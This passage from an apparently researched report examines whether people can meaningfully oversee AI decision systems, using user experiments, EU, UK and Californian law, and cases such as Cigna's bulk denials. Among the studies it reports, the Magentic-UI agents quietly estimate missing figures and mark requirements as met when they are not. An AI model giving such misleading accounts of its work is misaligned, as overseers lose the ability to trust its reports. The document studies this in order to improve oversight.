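| Summary of the reasoning | 58.5% | 43.6% | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 66.0% | 43.9% | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 57.3% | 40.9% | 67.7% | 46.9% |

The last column follows from the first two. People who saw only the answer accepted it 57.3% of the time, and 47.3% of the answers they accepted were wrong, so 27.1% of all answers were both wrong and accepted. Since half of all answers were wrong, these people accepted 27.1 ÷ 50, or 54.2%, of the wrong ones.

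People who saw arguments for and against an answer accepted the fewest wrong answers, and those who saw only an argument for it, the format closest to the refusal letter, accepted the most. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the 7.3-point difference between seeing both sides and seeing only the answer is about seven judgements. Even if all the judgements were independent, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 30% of the time.

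These figures only partly support the abstract, in which Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and after-the-fact explanations make people accept more answers whether or not they are correct, and that only arguments for and against help people tell the difference. The one-sided argument did raise acceptance of both right and wrong answers. But the full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by nearly 15 points, one of the largest effects in the study, and left acceptance of wrong ones almost unchanged. It tied with the two-sided format for the highest accuracy, at 60.4%. The summary also helped slightly, raising acceptance of right answers and lowering acceptance of wrong ones.

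Which of the two best formats is preferable depends on how often the system is wrong. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions, 50 of them wrong, and officials accept them at the rates in the table. Compared with the full reasoning, arguments for and against would stop three or four more wrong decisions and lead officials to reject about 70 more right ones. (In practice, officials would probably become less suspicious if errors were that rare.)

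The arguments against an answer could also be generic. Those against one correct answer to a calculus problem were mostly lists of mistakes someone might make, such as misapplying a symmetry rule. Such a list can create doubt without identifying a real error. Debate, which helped people in the experiment by Carro and colleagues, may do better because each side can respond to the other's actual argument.

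Participants were poor judges of which explanations helped them. In 83.0% of cases, they said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the model reached its answer, even though a different model had written the argument. They said the same of the full reasoning in 56.5% of cases. They accepted 86.7% of the answers when they found the full reasoning helpful and 35.6% when they did not, but they judged fewer answers correctly when they found it helpful (55.8%, compared with 66.7%). An office that chose a format for its letters by asking officials which they found most helpful might therefore pick the wrong one.

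### Law-school questions

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that explanations helped much more. Eighty university students answered ten logical-reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. All of them saw ChatGPT-5's answers, six of which were right. One group saw only the answers, and the others also saw explanations written by the model, explanations written by people, or the probability that the model gave each option.

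| What people saw | Accuracy | Agreed with right answers | Recovered from wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Model-written explanations | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Expert-written explanations | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

Recovery here means rejecting the model's wrong answer and choosing the right one. Replacing one wrong answer with another did not count, so these figures are not directly comparable with the acceptance rates for the science problems. Still, agreement with right answers and recovery from wrong ones both rose, which would not happen if the explanations were only convincing. The group with model-written explanations was also the only one to beat the model's own accuracy of 60%, but its members left more than half of the model's mistakes uncorrected.

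One likely reason for the better result is that readers could check the explanations themselves. A question of this kind contains all the information needed to answer it, so a careful reader can compare the explanation with the passage. In the science experiment, most participants did not know the mathematics needed to check a step in a calculus solution.

The content of the explanations may also matter. Cohen and colleagues asked the model for one or two sentences about every option, so readers could see what it had written about the right option even when it chose a wrong one. This is closer to giving arguments for and against than to a one-sided defence. But the expert explanations, which also included texts for the wrong options, helped much less. The two experiments also used different participants and models, so we cannot tell from comparing them which factor mattered most.

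Cohen and colleagues had less success with visual puzzles, in which people choose the missing panel in a pattern of shapes. In one experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing a model's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation in words or as a heat map. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Average confidence rose only after the explanation, from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5.

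In a second experiment with the puzzles, people given explanations in words recovered from 16.2% of the wrong answers, and people given probabilities recovered from 37.5%, although the differences between groups could be due to chance. Words may have helped less here because a reader has to translate a sentence about shapes back into the picture before checking it. The puzzle experiments also used different models, including the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

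### When the evidence is at hand

An official has the man's file as well as the letter. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar arrangement with 208 people who judged a fact-checking system. For each of eight claims, participants saw a verdict of true or false, which was wrong half the time, and could click to open the two documents behind it. They had five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research.

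People who saw an explanation of the verdict accepted 76.1% of the right verdicts and 39.5% of the wrong ones. With an explanation of the system's uncertainty, the rates were 71.4% and 32.1%. With no explanation, they were 72.8% and 35.5%. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant. The gap between the two rates was 37 to 39 points in every group, compared with 6 to 21 points for the science problems. The tasks were too different for an exact comparison, but the larger gap fits the idea that people catch mistakes mainly when they can check the answer against something.

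People read less when they were given an explanation. Of those without one, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups that had one. This did not measurably increase overreliance, and some participants said that mismatches between the explanation and the evidence helped them spot faulty logic. Reading less is more worrying in the benefits claim, because an official who reads the letter first may not look closely enough at the file to notice that the payslip is missing.

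Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers to a question instead of one, with a short explanation of each. This raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3% on the questions where the model was least confident, which ranged from science to detecting deception. The model's own accuracy was slightly lower, at 37.7%, taking its most common answer from 20 runs.

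People's accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model got right, but by only 5.3 points on questions it got wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. People tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was right. Showing alternatives may therefore help little if people treat the first one as the system's recommendation.

### Results across many studies

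The combined results of many experiments are less encouraging than those from the law-school questions alone. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled experiments comparing explained AI support with no support (4,589 participants) and with the AI's answer alone (7,706 participants). People did better with explained support than with no support, but only slightly better than with the answer alone. The reported gains were larger in studies with a higher risk of bias, so the true gain may be smaller still. The type of explanation made no significant difference on average.

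The average effect can be small even if explanations have large effects in some settings. The analysis also measures overall performance, so an explanation could score well by helping people accept right answers, even if it didn't help them catch wrong ones.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed 74 studies by a stricter standard, comparing people working with AI against whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The visual-puzzle results look much weaker by this standard. Students in the second experiment solved 24.6% of the puzzles alone and between 53.5% and 60.5% with AI support. The model alone solved 60%, so the combination gained almost nothing over the model.

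The reanalysis expresses the difference as Hedges' g, roughly the difference in average performance divided by the standard deviation. In studies that gave explanations but did not tell people the right answer after each case, people and AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31, 95% interval −0.48 to −0.11). In studies that gave both explanations and the right answers, g was 0.30 (95% interval −0.18 to 0.48). In studies without explanations, there was no evidence that learning the right answers made a difference.

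Berger and colleagues suggest that an explanation draws attention to particular facts, and that feedback then teaches people when those facts are a reliable guide. This makes sense, but only ten of the 74 studies gave such feedback, and none compared people with and without it. Studies with feedback may have had better results for other reasons, such as easier tasks. The typical study lasted a single session with about 30 cases, while an official might decide thousands.

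An official also gets much less feedback than these participants did. If the office wrongly refuses the man and he does not appeal, the official may never learn of the mistake.

### People who supervise agents

An agent's user has to judge a series of actions as well as a final answer. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies of this, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The participants used Magentic-UI, a system with an agent that browses the web and writes code. Users can follow the agent's steps, edit its plan or take over while it works.

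In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. One was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Of the 12 completed attempts, 10 gave a wrong figure. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price, so it estimated it, and only three of those participants noticed. The trace recorded the agent's steps, but participants found it long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final answer.

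The second study compared three formats for summarizing an agent's finished runs. People identified 39% of the wrong results with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The comparison is rough because each format had different tasks. People also took longest with the list. Those who accepted a wrong result often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. A flowchart can show that the agent opened the right website without showing that it misread the page.

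In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked the list of requirements and assumptions directly to the trace and compared this design with the ordinary one. Twelve new participants judged eight results, four with each design, and half the results were wrong. When people found an error, they took 230 seconds on average with the new design and 271 with the ordinary one. Overall accuracy was 77.1% with the new design and 72.9% with the ordinary one, but the study was too small for this difference to count as an improvement.

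The reported averages imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong results with each design, and that the whole difference in accuracy came from two right results that people rejected with the old design. Average confidence in the wrongly accepted results rose from 3.6 out of 7 with the old design to 4.8 with the new one. The new design put a green tick beside each requirement that the agent had recorded as met, even if the record was wrong, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the ticks contributed to this confidence.

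### Missing a fault while checking for it

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how people miss mistakes by having 36 people complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's program contained a fault that the supplied checks did not reveal. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They fixed the fault in 28 of 71 usable cases (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they did not fix it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

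In 65 of the 71 cases, these people did something beyond the required checks, such as running the program again or asking the agent to review it. In 40 cases they examined a risk specific to the task. In 35 of those they produced evidence that exposed the fault, and in 30 they recognised what the evidence meant. One program, for example, ignored refunds when it added up a customer's bill. Running the supplied example again would not reveal this, but a test with a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

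Seeing their results may have helped participants fix more faults. After the first three tasks, they learned which of their programs were faulty, and the share of hidden faults they fixed rose from 27.8% to 51.4%. This fits the reanalysis by Berger and colleagues, but because every participant saw their results, practice could also explain the improvement. Participants' confidence hardly changed between the two rounds.

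A visible failure had a briefer effect. People fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults when the agent had visibly failed on the previous task, but only 1 of 11 when one correct program came in between. The second figure comes from just six people. If this holds in larger samples, people will find it hard to stay alert to the occasional mistakes of a system that is usually right.

Developers describe similar habits. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers with experience of coding agents, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers rarely watched an agent while it ran. They put more effort into setting limits and agreeing a plan beforehand, and into reviewing the code afterwards. Some said they read every line of important code, but that unfamiliar code was slow to understand and they had to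 review it again after every correction.

To save time, developers often treated the agent's plan as a reliable record of what it had done and passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Both shortcuts failed in the experiments, where people accepted wrong results from Magentic-UI because the process looked reasonable and submitted faulty programs that had passed the supplied checks. The interviews were held in mid-2025, mostly with developers at one company, so they are weak evidence of how common these habits are now.

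### What probably carries over to layered ensembles

None of these experiments tested whether seeing a layered ensemble's drafts helps people judge its final output. The closest are the Magentic-UI studies, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues relate to multi-agent workflows, and the experiment by Xu and colleagues, in which a vote over 20 runs of one model decided the answer. Neither can show how people use conflicting texts from several models.

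The findings about confidence probably apply to ensembles too, because a tidy summary can reassure people no matter how many models contributed to it. The effect may be stronger if officials take the models' agreement as independent confirmation. Long traces should also be a bigger problem with more models.

The law-school result is less likely to apply to the man's letter. Checking the letter against the file would only confirm that its facts are true. To catch the mistake, the official would have to use the file and the rules to decide independently whether the man qualifies.

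A layered ensemble has one advantage over a single model, because its models can disagree. One second-layer model recommended paying the man, so the office already has an argument against the refusal and could show it beside the letter. That model assessed the claim itself, so its argument may be more specific than the generic objections in the science experiment. But the official might still favour whichever text came first, and if every draft contains the same mistake, the office has no dissenting draft to show.

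An office could test this with old claims whose correct outcomes it knows. One group of officials would see the ensemble's decision and the letter, and another would also see the best dissenting draft. The office would count how many right and wrong decisions each group accepted. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in overreliance from 54% to 47%, it would need each group to judge about 800 wrong decisions, roughly eight times as many as each group judged in the science experiment.

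## What does the law ask of the human overseer, and is it met in practice?

In the European Union (EU), the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that machines make alone. A benefits office therefore needs to know whether an official's signature turns the ensemble's refusal into a human decision. From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will also require certain systems to be built so that people can oversee them. The United Kingdom and California have their own tests of what a human reviewer must do.

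### When the machine has made the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree. Organisations may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. People must then at least be able to give their view, contest the decision and have a human step in. A refusal of help with rent clearly has legal effects, and a public office would probably need a law that authorises it to automate that decision.

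An office can't avoid Article 22 by adding a person who approves everything. In guidelines revised in 2018, European data protection authorities wrote that human review must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

An organisation that only supplies a score can also fall under Article 22. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA ruling. A lender had turned down a woman's loan application after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sent it negative information about her. When she asked for details, SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

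The German court had found that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases where the applicant's credit score is too low. The CJEU held that calculating a score is already an automated decision if the score plays a determining role. Otherwise, neither the credit agency nor the bank would have to explain the result, because the agency would not count as the one deciding and the bank would not know how the agency had calculated the score.

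The ruling gives no percentage above which a score becomes determining. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* notes that the German court still had to establish whether the score had been determining in this case. For the benefits office, a high rate of agreement would be a warning sign, but not proof, that the ensemble's output was determining. Officials who sign 99% of the ensemble's refusals may be approving them unread, or they may be checking each one carefully and finding that the ensemble is usually right. To tell which, a regulator would have to look at how they work.

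The same reasoning might apply inside a layered ensemble. Suppose an outside company supplies the second-layer model that checks for signs of hidden income, and the aggregator follows that model's output in almost every case. The company could then be making the decision in the sense of the SCHUFA ruling, even though two more steps follow. The ruling concerned one score and one bank, so this would hold only if a court agreed to extend the ruling.

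### What explanation people can demand

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. Lawyers long disagreed about whether this meant a general description of the system or an explanation of the individual result. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU decided that people have a right to an explanation of both the mechanism and its result.

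A mobile phone operator refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had treated her as unable to pay that amount. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain facts about her equal weight, but the score it disclosed suggested that her credit was very good. An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought she should receive the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the company's account.

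The CJEU instead requires the company to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a formula alone nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, and the system's complexity does not excuse the company from meeting it. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different.

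A company that considers part of the explanation a trade secret must give the information to the regulator or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. The CJEU held that EU law does not allow a rule like Austria's, which generally denied access where it would reveal a business secret.

The words "actually applied" come close to a legal requirement that explanations be faithful. A convincing account of how a sensible system might have decided would not satisfy them. But the woman had reason to doubt her explanation because it contradicted the outcome. The ruling provides no method for detecting a false explanation that fits the outcome, like the one in the letter about the man's savings.

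The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025, including to Article 22. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes them as still under negotiation, and Freshfields expects an agreement in the first half of 2027.

### The AI Act's duties and their new dates

Most of the AI Act's duties apply to high-risk systems. Annex III lists uses that count as high-risk, including deciding whether people are eligible for essential public benefits. A system made of several models is not exempt, since the European Commission considers the Act's existing definition of an AI system broad enough to cover agents.

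Article 14 deals with human oversight. Under the current wording, which appears in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider (the organisation that develops the system) must deliver it in a form that enables overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output, a tendency called automation bias
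- interpret the output correctly, with the tools and methods available
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- stop it safely.

When a system identifies someone at a distance by their face or other physical traits, two competent people must normally confirm the identification before anyone acts on it. No such rule applies to benefits decisions. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

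Article 14 does not require overseers to know why the system produced a particular output. For example, an official could correctly interpret a refusal as a recommendation that is often wrong when documents are missing, without knowing which of the seven models caused it.

*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act puts too much of the responsibility for automation bias on providers and does not adequately address the design and working conditions that cause it. A provider can warn of the bias in the manual, but the deployer decides how many cases each official must finish in a day. This division would matter less in a benefits office that built its own ensemble, because the office would be both provider and deployer.

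According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, people can ask the deployer of a high-risk system to explain a decision based on its output if the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions that a person makes based on the output. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

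In July 2026, an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the start of Articles 14 and 26 from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. The main reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendment also softened a general duty to make sure that staff understand AI. Organisations must now take measures to support that understanding, but do not have to guarantee any particular level of it.

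The amended text on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives public authorities longer to comply, until 2 August 2030, if their system was in service before the new start date and its design has not changed significantly since. Language models go out of date quickly, so an office may well replace one or more of its seven models before then. The regulation does not settle whether this would count as a significant change.

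It is also unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The Omnibus postponed three sections of the Act, and Article 86 is in none of them, so read literally it has applied since 2 August 2026, the date also given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are among those postponed. The grace period for existing systems also seems to cover the whole Act apart from its bans. An applicant who relied on Article 86 today could argue that it applies, but might lose.

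### The British and Californian tests

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but has since rewritten Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision depends on profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, such as inferring a man's hidden income from a missing payslip.

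The Act also makes automation easier. The change took effect on 5 February 2026, and Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes it as a move from a general ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them make representations about it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health information.

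The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on this in March. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the reviewer should assess the decision while it can still be changed, take the relevant data into account, and have the discretion and authority to alter the outcome. Reviewers also need enough training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks. These requirements apply to every decision, so checking a random sample is not enough. The organisation should also keep a record of what the reviewer did. Designing the system or entering data does not count as human involvement.

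These criteria are demanding but not yet final. According to Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment*, the finished guidance was expected later in 2026, with a statutory code to follow. Ministers can also make regulations that define what counts as meaningful involvement. The Act itself sets a much lower standard for the intelligence services. Their decisions are entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them, so the opportunity is enough even if nobody uses it.

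California's rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. According to Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology*, a business substantially replaces human decision-making when it uses the technology's output without human involvement. Human involvement requires a reviewer to know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision based on that analysis.

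The California Privacy Protection Agency lists rights to obtain information about automated decision-making technology and to opt out of its use. Bloomberg Government's *California’s ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape* reports complaints that an earlier, broader draft of the definition could have covered spreadsheets and calculators. The rules generally bind for-profit businesses, which must comply from 1 January 2027, according to Wilson Elser's *California's ADMT Regulations*. They could apply to a large private landlord that screens tenants, but not to a public benefits office.

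| Law | What it looks for in the human role | Covers a public benefits office? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | The decision does not rest solely on automated processing | Yes | In force |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Overseers can understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it | Yes | Starts December 2027; August 2030 for unchanged public systems already in use |
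| UK, Article 22A | Meaningful involvement in taking the decision | Yes | In force since February 2026 |
| California | A reviewer interprets the output, analyses it with other relevant information and can change the decision | No | Compliance from January 2027 |

### The benefits claim under these rules

The official has to know what the ensemble does badly. A warning that it tends to treat missing documents as signs of hidden income would be more useful here than the seven texts, and Article 14 would oblige the office, as provider, to make such limitations clear. To meet the British draft guidance, the official would also have to read the man's file, not just the letter, before the refusal takes effect, weigh the facts in it and be free to decide differently. None of these laws requires the official to trace the refusal through the layers.

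The man's rights depend on what the official did. If the official signed without reading the file, the decision was automated, and in the EU the man could ask for human intervention, contest the refusal and demand an explanation of what the ensemble did with his data. Someone in the office would have to find that out, even if the official never needed to know.

If the official read the file and decided independently, Article 22 would not apply, and the GDPR's right to an explanation might not either. The man would have to rely on Article 86, once it applies, and on ordinary benefits law, which usually gives a right to reasons and an appeal. Careful review by an official can therefore weaken his claim to learn what the ensemble did. This is reasonable if the official gives the real grounds for the decision, but much less so if the official merely adopts the letter.

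These laws do not require a person to write the explanation, so an office may use an explainer. The letter about the savings would still fail the test in the Dun & Bradstreet ruling if the decision was automated, because the ensemble refused the claim over the missing payslip. Sending the man all seven texts would probably fail too, since the court rejected a detailed description of every step. A short letter telling him that the office would probably have paid if the payslip had been on file would come closest to what the court suggested.

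The office would need to run the system repeatedly with and without a payslip to support that "probably". The Dun & Bradstreet ruling concerned a credit score calculated from a set of factors and gives no guidance on explaining a result that might differ on the next run.

The same letter could be lawful in another case. If the official had read the bank statements and refused the claim because of the savings, the letter would correctly state the official's reason, although the official might have misapplied the rules. A regulator could not distinguish the two cases from the letter alone, which is a good reason to keep the record of human involvement that the ICO recommends.

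*Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by BEUC, a federation of European consumer groups, argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge a decision effectively. The CJEU gave the equivalent right in the GDPR this purpose, so it would be natural to read Article 86 the same way, but the article's wording does not mention it.

### Can overseers do what the law assumes?

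These tests assume that a trained person with authority will catch enough mistakes to protect the people affected. Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, disputed this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), a review of 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some left the final decision to a human, and some called for that human to have a meaningful role.

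Green argued that people are mostly unable to do what such policies expect. They defer to wrong advice, override good advice, and often add biases of their own. An oversight rule then does harm by making a flawed system appear safe enough to use. If something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame the official who signed. Green proposed that an agency first be required to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and to show by experiment that the planned oversight works. The public could then review that case before the system goes into use.

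Article 14 of the AI Act describes human oversight as a way to reduce the risks that remain after other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy, have been applied. It doesn't treat oversight as a substitute for a sound system. The legal scholar Johann Laux accepts much of the evidence that overseers are unreliable, but concludes that institutions should be designed to distrust them. In a 2023 paper he proposed measures such as having several people decide together, limiting how long they serve, and making them justify their decisions. An official can also do things that have little to do with spotting errors, such as telephoning the man to ask for his payslip.

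These replies answer the claim that oversight is useless better than the claim that it makes bad systems look acceptable. Under both the GDPR and the British rules, the safeguards for automated decisions don't apply if an office can show meaningful human involvement, so the office has a reason to describe a quick signature as a review. Green's demand for evidence would address this directly, but Article 14 does not require an office to measure how many wrong decisions its officials catch.

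A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, adds that accurate systems are harder to supervise because people come to trust them. Its claim that Article 14 does not acknowledge such problems is too strong, since the current text explicitly names over-reliance. But the text requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of it, and in the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who knew that the supplied checks were limited still missed most of the hidden faults.

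### Professionals who followed biased advice

The EU's research service, the Joint Research Centre, tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Some used a system that discriminated, and others used one programmed to be fair.

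The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Decisions made with the fair system showed less gender bias, although the professionals' own prejudices still affected those decisions. In later interviews, the professionals said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation.

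This result is more relevant to the law than those of most laboratory studies because the participants worked in the fields concerned and Article 14 names risks to fundamental rights as something oversight should reduce. Discrimination is hard to spot partly because it is usually a pattern across many cases. A banker who sees a recommendation to refuse one woman a loan may have no way of knowing that the system would have approved the same application from a man. The result suggests that giving each official one case at a time is a poor way to catch a system that treats a whole group unfairly. It doesn't show that professionals would miss an error they could find in a single file, such as a wrong total on a bank statement.

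### Approval in bulk

In 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported on a program that the American health insurer Cigna used to compare the tests and treatments on a claim with the patient's diagnosis. If the two did not match Cigna's list of acceptable combinations, the program marked the claim for refusal and passed it to a company doctor to sign. According to internal records, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor described signing off refusals in batches of 50 without opening the patients' files.

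Cigna disputed the account. It described the program as a simple way to speed up payment for routine procedures, and said nobody went without care because of the reviews, which took place after treatment. Patients could still receive a bill. The program was a fixed set of rules rather than a language model, and such rules can identify a mismatch correctly, but the doctors could not have judged whether an individual patient had needed the test.

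These reviewers were qualified doctors with the authority to approve a claim, which is much of what the laws require. They would have satisfied a rule that covered only qualifications and authority, but they lacked time and, according to the report, did not look at the relevant information. Their reviews would not count as meaningful involvement under the British draft guidance, which covers what the reviewer did in each case as well as the reviewer's powers.

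Nobody has good figures on how common this is. A draft impact assessment by the ICO (2026) refers to evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Agreement rates alone would not show how common it is, for the same reason as in the benefits office, but review times could. If officials spend ten seconds on a file with three months of bank statements, their office can't plausibly claim that they are reading it.

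### The Minab strike

The most serious recent dispute about a human's final say comes from war, which the AI Act does not cover. In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system supplied by the software company Palantir, helped the US military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports that cited US officials and blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

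Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Palantir maintains there is no evidence its software was at fault. The system reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. According to The Next Web in June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision, and he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in that strike.

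Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, nobody outside it can tell whether the error began with old data, a model's output or the people who approved the target. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, though many teams may have worked in parallel. Even if a person approved every strike, investigators would need to establish how long that person had to decide, what information was available and whether anyone could have stopped the attack.

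## How can a person stay in charge without understanding everything?

An office can keep control of an ensemble without a full explanation of any single decision. Doing so takes money and staff time and sometimes reduces accuracy, and researchers have only partly tested most of the proposed methods.

### Using fewer models

A smaller system gives the official less to read. Measuring how much accuracy it loses requires a fair comparison. A seven-model ensemble uses roughly seven times as much computation as one model, so the single model should get a similar amount, for example by answering the same question several times and taking the most common answer.

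Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine studies. Systems in which models read one another's work averaged 4.2 percentage points below single models that had repeated attempts or a matched budget. In one study, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time on average, and a debate among five agents was right 71.5% of the time. A majority vote among the same agents before the debate was right 74.7% of the time, so debating lowered accuracy.

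*PACE* found no advantage for debate or Mixture-of-Agents on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. On the same test, however, *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) reports small gains of 1.3 points for debate and 2.7 for Mixture-of-Agents over repeated answers from one model using comparable compute.

The effect of using a team of agents instead of one can be much larger on tasks that take many steps. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared 260 set-ups with matched computing budgets. Teams did up to 80.8% better than one agent on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, and up to 70.0% worse on planning tasks where each step depends on the last. Adding agents tended to worsen results once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform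 Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, also favour the single agent on questions that combine several facts, but they expect teams to catch up when one model struggles to use everything in a long input.

Stronger models seem to benefit less from a planning agent. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), adding one raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate on office tasks from 72.7% to 74.8%. With Opus 4.6, the rate was 78.7% without the planning agent and 78.8% with it, and the single agent was cheaper.

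A benefits office could therefore try one model, or two with fixed roles, before it builds a 3-3-1 ensemble. But the simpler system might be worse in ways that average accuracy doesn't measure. *Specialists or Generalists?* (2026) found that a group of models was better at recognising very weak essays, while a single model did as well or better on middling ones with a quarter of the calls. If the office removes the second layer, it also loses the draft that recommended paying the man, which was the official's best warning.

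### Letting a simple rule decide

The office could also use language models only to read documents and leave the final decision to a process a person can follow. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes such a system for British naturalisation. The system turns the legislation into formal rules, and ordinary software applies them to the applicant's data, so the same data always produce the same answer.

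A language model can write rules from past cases when no written rule settles a decision. Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026), in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, gave a language model small samples of labelled cases and asked for one rule at a time. After each round, their software gave more weight to the cases that the existing rules got wrong. The finished rule sets were short, with medians between 4.5 and 13.5 rules, and could be applied without a language model. They matched or beat most other readable methods, but the main comparisons do not show how much accuracy they lose compared with opaque methods.

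For data that already come as a table, the loss often seems small:

- Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.
- *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes a method that makes each prediction a weighted average of known cases, with weights that anyone can inspect. Over 55 datasets, its accuracy was 82.88%, within 0.2% of the opaque model it was based on.
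- In *IDEA* (2026), a language model supplied the factors and a simple formula combined them. Replacing the formula with a small neural network added 0.7 points on average over three datasets, which could be due to chance.

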